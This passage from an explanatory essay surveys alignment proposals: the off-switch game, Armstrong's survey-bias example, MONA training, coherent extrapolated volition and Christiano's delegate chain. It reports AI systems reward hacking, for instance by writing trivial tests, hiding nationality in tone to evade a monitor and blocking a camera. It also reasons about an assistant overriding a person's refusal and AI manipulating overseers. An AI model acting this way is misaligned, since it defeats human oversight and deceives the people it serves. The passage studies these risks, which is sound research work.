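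### Learning a fixed but unknown function

A defender of the rule can accept all this evidence that people are confused and still hold that U_now exists. The AI would treat U_now as an unknown fact and keep revising its estimate, as an AI with a fixed date can. Its uncertainty might even make it safer, because it would have a reason to consult people before acting.

The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this idea in 2017 as the off-switch game. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, explains it with an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's co-authors. A robot assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a traveller. It estimates that the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, she refuses in the 40 percent of cases where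 the booking would be bad for her. In the other 60 percent, the booking is worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

Asking helps less when the assistant is more confident. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40, and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Now suppose the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability ε, perhaps because she misunderstands her own wishes. Asking and following her answer is then worth

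0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε

When ε is above about 1.2 percent, this is less than 40, so the assistant books without asking. With the first range, the limit is about 31 percent. The less an AI thinks it has left to learn, the fewer mistakes people can make before it stops deferring to them.

People probably make mistakes more than 1.2 percent of the time. In Keswani and colleagues' kidney experiment, participants changed their answer to the same case 6 to 20 percent of the time. If those changes came from independent random errors, even the lowest rate would mean about 3 percent of answers were wrong. At that error rate, the assistant could still ask her, but it would book the hotel even if she refused. It would estimate only about a 22 percent chance that she had refused a good hotel by mistake, but a good hotel is worth 45 points on average and a bad one loses only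 5.

If the assistant's initial estimates are sensible, overriding her may serve her well. But designers make an AI uncertain about people's values because they can't specify those values correctly, and Neth thinks it is presumably just as hard to specify good initial estimates of them. A wrong estimate also matters more when the decision is permanent. Neth uses Russell's example of a plan to stop climate change that would turn the sky orange forever, which a confident AI might carry out without asking anyone.

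The guarantee that an AI will defer also assumes that the AI maximises expected utility and is certain that it will revise its probabilities correctly. An AI that gives extra weight to the worst case can reasonably refuse information because it might be misled. Correct revision is also too hard to compute in general, so a real AI could only approximate it. Finally, the guarantee assumes that asking does not change what the traveller wants, an assumption that Neth sets aside but warns may be important.

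Armstrong has raised a related problem. An AI that learns its goal while it acts may bias the learning towards a goal on which it can score highly. Suppose a town's residents want either preservation or growth, with equal probability. The AI earns 10 points for preserving the town if they want preservation, 6 for developing it if they want growth, and nothing for serving the wrong goal. A fair survey always reveals what they want. A leading survey reports "preservation" whenever they want it, and also 80 percent of the time when they want growth.

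| How the AI treats the survey | Expected score with fair survey | Expected score with leading survey |
|---|---|---|
| The result defines its goal | 8 | 9.6 |
| The result is evidence about what residents already want | 8 | 5.6 |

In the first row, the AI prefers the leading survey because it gets the easier goal 90 percent of the time. In the second, it prefers the fair survey because the leading one often leads it to pursue a goal the residents don't want. A fixed present function therefore removes the reason to bias the learning, but only if the residents wanted something definite before the AI asked. If they construct their preferences while answering, the survey's wording partly determines what they want, and the AI again has a reason to prefer the leading survey, as in the first row.

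### Approval in advance

People who lack a complete utility function can still provide the standard for judging an AI's decisions. The simplest way is to let them approve or reject each of the AI's actions before they see the results, based on their own forecasts.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method of this kind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each situation s, the AI learns to take the action a with the highest value of

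r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that actually follow it, whereas MONA credits it only with r_I and r_A.

MONA removes one reason for an AI to change people. Suppose flattering an overseer today would make her approve of everything tomorrow. Ordinary training would reinforce the flattery because of tomorrow's approval, while MONA would reinforce it only if it earned more approval today. Farquhar and colleagues prove, within their causal model, that an agent trained with MONA has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards. The agent still has an incentive to control the approval it is about to get, so MONA doesn't prevent flattery that works immediately.

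The MONA paper tested its training method in three settings. In one, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem, then wrote code and was rewarded if the code passed those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests and then code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward during training but did better on separate, more thorough tests.

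In another, the model summarised a loan application and then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow pointed to the right decision 70 percent of the time and nationality did so every time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. After ordinary training, the model got round the monitor by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries. In one example, it described an English applicant more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant with identical finances. After training with MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

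The last setting was a small grid world in which an agent was meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw the box go in, but the agent could block the camera and collect a reward for two boxes. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original data that the agent cheated this way 91.5 percent of the time under ordinary training and behaved as intended 7.7 percent of the time. With MONA, it cheated 0 percent of the time and behaved as intended 99.9 percent of the time.

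A perfect evaluator gave the approval in that experiment, but no human overseer can be perfect. Heath replaced it with evaluators that had to learn what to approve. The agent trained with the best of them never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Too little training may explain the low rate, since that agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment.

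The approval also has to be independent of the results. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the decisions that a second, fixed model made from the loan summaries, the first model again learned to pass on the applicant's nationality. This requirement is the opposite of Liang and colleagues' method, in which shoppers rated a chatbot after seeing how their purchases had turned out.

An overseer who judges plans beforehand will reject good ones that she doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues mention a move that the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant. MONA would have been unlikely to teach AlphaGo that move.

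The overseer may also approve bad plans. The podcast host Daniel Filan asked David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, about an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo. In the example, an AI writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, thinks it will sell well and approves the paragraph, without realising that the book will be propaganda for AI. Her approval then rewards the first step of a long manipulation. Lindner argued more generally that training favours a harmful plan only if it looks at least as good to the overseer as the honest alternatives, and that the early steps of harmful plans will usually look strange.

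Expert help might not be enough. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who consults a prediction market, where people bet on how well an action will turn out. In the loan experiment, traders who noticed the hidden nationality would correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the cheating without knowing why the traders were so confident.

Cautious overseers might reject the implant when it would have been good for people. Or they might approve it because the first year looked harmless, even though over decades it would make people unable to disagree with one another. MONA would not have rewarded the AI for causing this later harm, but it can't prevent a harm that no overseer foresees.

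### What people would want if they knew more

Coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, tries to correct present people's judgement instead of relying on it. The AI starts with people as they are and works out what they would want under better conditions. It then scores outcomes by those wishes. Yudkowsky idealised four things:

- Knowledge: people would know more of the relevant facts.
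- Thought: they would think faster, and so could consider more arguments.
- Character: they would be closer to the people they wish they were.
- Development: they would have grown up further together, and so have influenced one another for longer.

The first two would help Alice if she wanted a burger only because she misunderstood her illness. The third would help if she wished she cared more about her health. The fourth is different in kind because it adds experiences and relationships that have never existed and uses the values that would result from them.

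Under this proposal, an AI gains nothing by manipulating real people as long as the starting date stays fixed, because the idealised judges develop from people as they were on that date. If the date moves, the AI again has a reason to influence people, because the next extrapolation will start from them as they are then.

Someone still has to choose the idealisation. Suppose a person would end up favouring the implant if she studied its benefits first, but opposing it if she studied its risks first. She would know the same facts in both cases, so "what she would want if she knew more" has no single answer until someone chooses an order. Designers also have to decide whose minds to include, how long the imagined reflection lasts and what to do if people still disagree at the end.

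Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to guide how the AI extrapolates those wishes. This gives designers less control, but they must still choose the initial procedure for finding out what people wish. He also wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and to hold back where they conflict. This would limit the damage from a disputed way of idealising people's wishes, but the designers would have to specify how much agreement is enough.

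Paul's argument makes the ideal of fuller knowledge hard to apply to the implant. If people can learn what sharing thoughts is like only by doing it, the idealised judges must have done it. But the experience might change their values so much that they would approve of the implant for that reason alone. Judges who had never shared thoughts would lack the knowledge the ideal requires.

### Passing the judgement to a later self

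Christiano's 2012 formalisation also relied on hypothetical people in unusual conditions. He later worried that such people might reach bad conclusions, and that an AI might be unable to reason about such an abstract goal. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sketches an alternative that uses people living fairly ordinary lives. The paper is mainly about how to train an AI to report what it knows, such as whether someone has tampered with a camera. If an AI answered such questions honestly, people could ask what its actions would do to them over the next day, without having to ask whether the distant future would be good.

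Suppose a woman starts the process on a Monday, with the implant still undecided:

1. She asks the AI about the different Tuesdays that its actions could lead to, and decides which version of herself she would most trust to judge next. In one, she has eaten, slept and talked with friends. In another, she has missed a meal and is anxious. She picks the first.
2. The AI predicts which possible Wednesday self the chosen Tuesday self would pick. She might prefer one who has read about the implant's safety trials to one whom a salesman has rushed into having it fitted.
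3. The AI predicts the Wednesday self's choice in the same way. If she expected to be ill on Thursday, she might name a wise friend instead.

The chain continues for a long time, and the delegates gradually learn to judge things that the woman on Monday can't. The AI chooses its present action by predicting how much the last delegate would like it. All of this happens in the AI's predictions, before it acts. The woman's present values start the process, but she only has to apply them to the next day.

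Christiano and colleagues only expect an AI to keep people safe and to gather money and other resources that people can use once they know what they want. It doesn't have to predict a distant delegate's opinions in detail. This assumes people can be kept safe and reasonably happy in the meantime and are willing to postpone the larger decisions. The decision about the implant would probably be postponed, unless waiting would remove the choice.

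#### Separating the judges from the world they judge

Gathering resources is hard in a competitive world, so the AI might find it easier to make later people content with less. Christiano and colleagues want to prevent this by having people from one possible future judge a different one. Suppose the AI can either build up resources or persuade people to want little. People in the resource-rich world would rate their world 7, and the contented people would rate theirs 9. If people judged only their own world, the AI would choose persuasion. A delegate from outside both worlds might rate the first 7 and the second 2, and the AI couldn't raise the second rating by making the contented people even happier. Hibbard's simulated evaluators are also separate from the world they judge, but they are present people, not later delegates.

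Someone could still manipulate the delegates. Christiano and colleagues imagine a cleverly chosen ten-second advertisement that leads a person to decide, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. She would notice nothing wrong when she saw it. But she could have seen many other advertisements, and beforehand she has no strong preference among them. Suppose that of 1,000 possible later selves, only the one who saw this advertisement gives a future full of paperclips 10 points, and the others give it 0. The average is 0.01, so the AI has almost no reason to pursue that future. The AI needs to understand only that the advertisement's result is unusual, not how the advertisement works.

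An unusual result can still be a good one. People reason well in ordinary air, and many other mixtures of gases might slowly drive them mad. If the AI averaged over every possible atmosphere, most of the later selves would be mad, and it would treat the sane ones as exceptions. Christiano and colleagues would therefore have the AI favour conditions like those humans are adapted to. It couldn't simply favour whatever would happen by default, because that might include other people's attempts at manipulation.

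#### Objections to the chain

Small mistakes could accumulate. If each daily choice had a 0.1 percent chance of sending the chain permanently wrong, the chance of it not going wrong would be about 69 percent over a year and less than 3 percent over ten. Christiano and colleagues accept this risk because people already take it whenever they make choices that affect who they will be tomorrow and rely on that person to choose well in turn. But a person learns from what happens each day, while the AI has to predict the whole chain, so its prediction errors may accumulate too.

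The prediction may be especially poor if a delegate picks a successor from an unlikely world. An AI that is good at gathering resources has to understand the futures it expects, but not every strange future a delegate might prefer. To address this, Christiano proposes using delegates who closely resemble the people who will really exist, and relying on general predictions about them, such as that they won't want to be powerless.

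It is also unclear how to get the last delegate's opinion about a decision made on a Monday long before, since she is busy with her own life. The AI could imagine explaining the decision to a simulated copy of her, but the copy would know that her situation wasn't real and might judge differently because of it. Christiano would rather have each delegate say only what she wants to happen next in her own world. If the AI predicted that it would have gathered too few resources to give her this, it would choose a different action on Monday.

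That gives delegates a reason to hide their disappointment. Suppose one of them realises that the AI served her badly years ago, and that if she says so, it will choose a different past in which she and her children never exist. She may say she is satisfied. If most delegates favoured their own world in this way, the AI would lose its reason to gather resources for them. Asking people only about the world they live in would not help, because the AI could then gain by manipulating them into liking that world. Christiano has conceded that he doesn't know how to handle this problem, though he expects other ways of defining human values to have worse versions of it. Delegates would be less likely to hide anything if they didn't know how the AI used their answers, but the chain is supposed to make them wiser, and wiser people are more likely to work out how it does.
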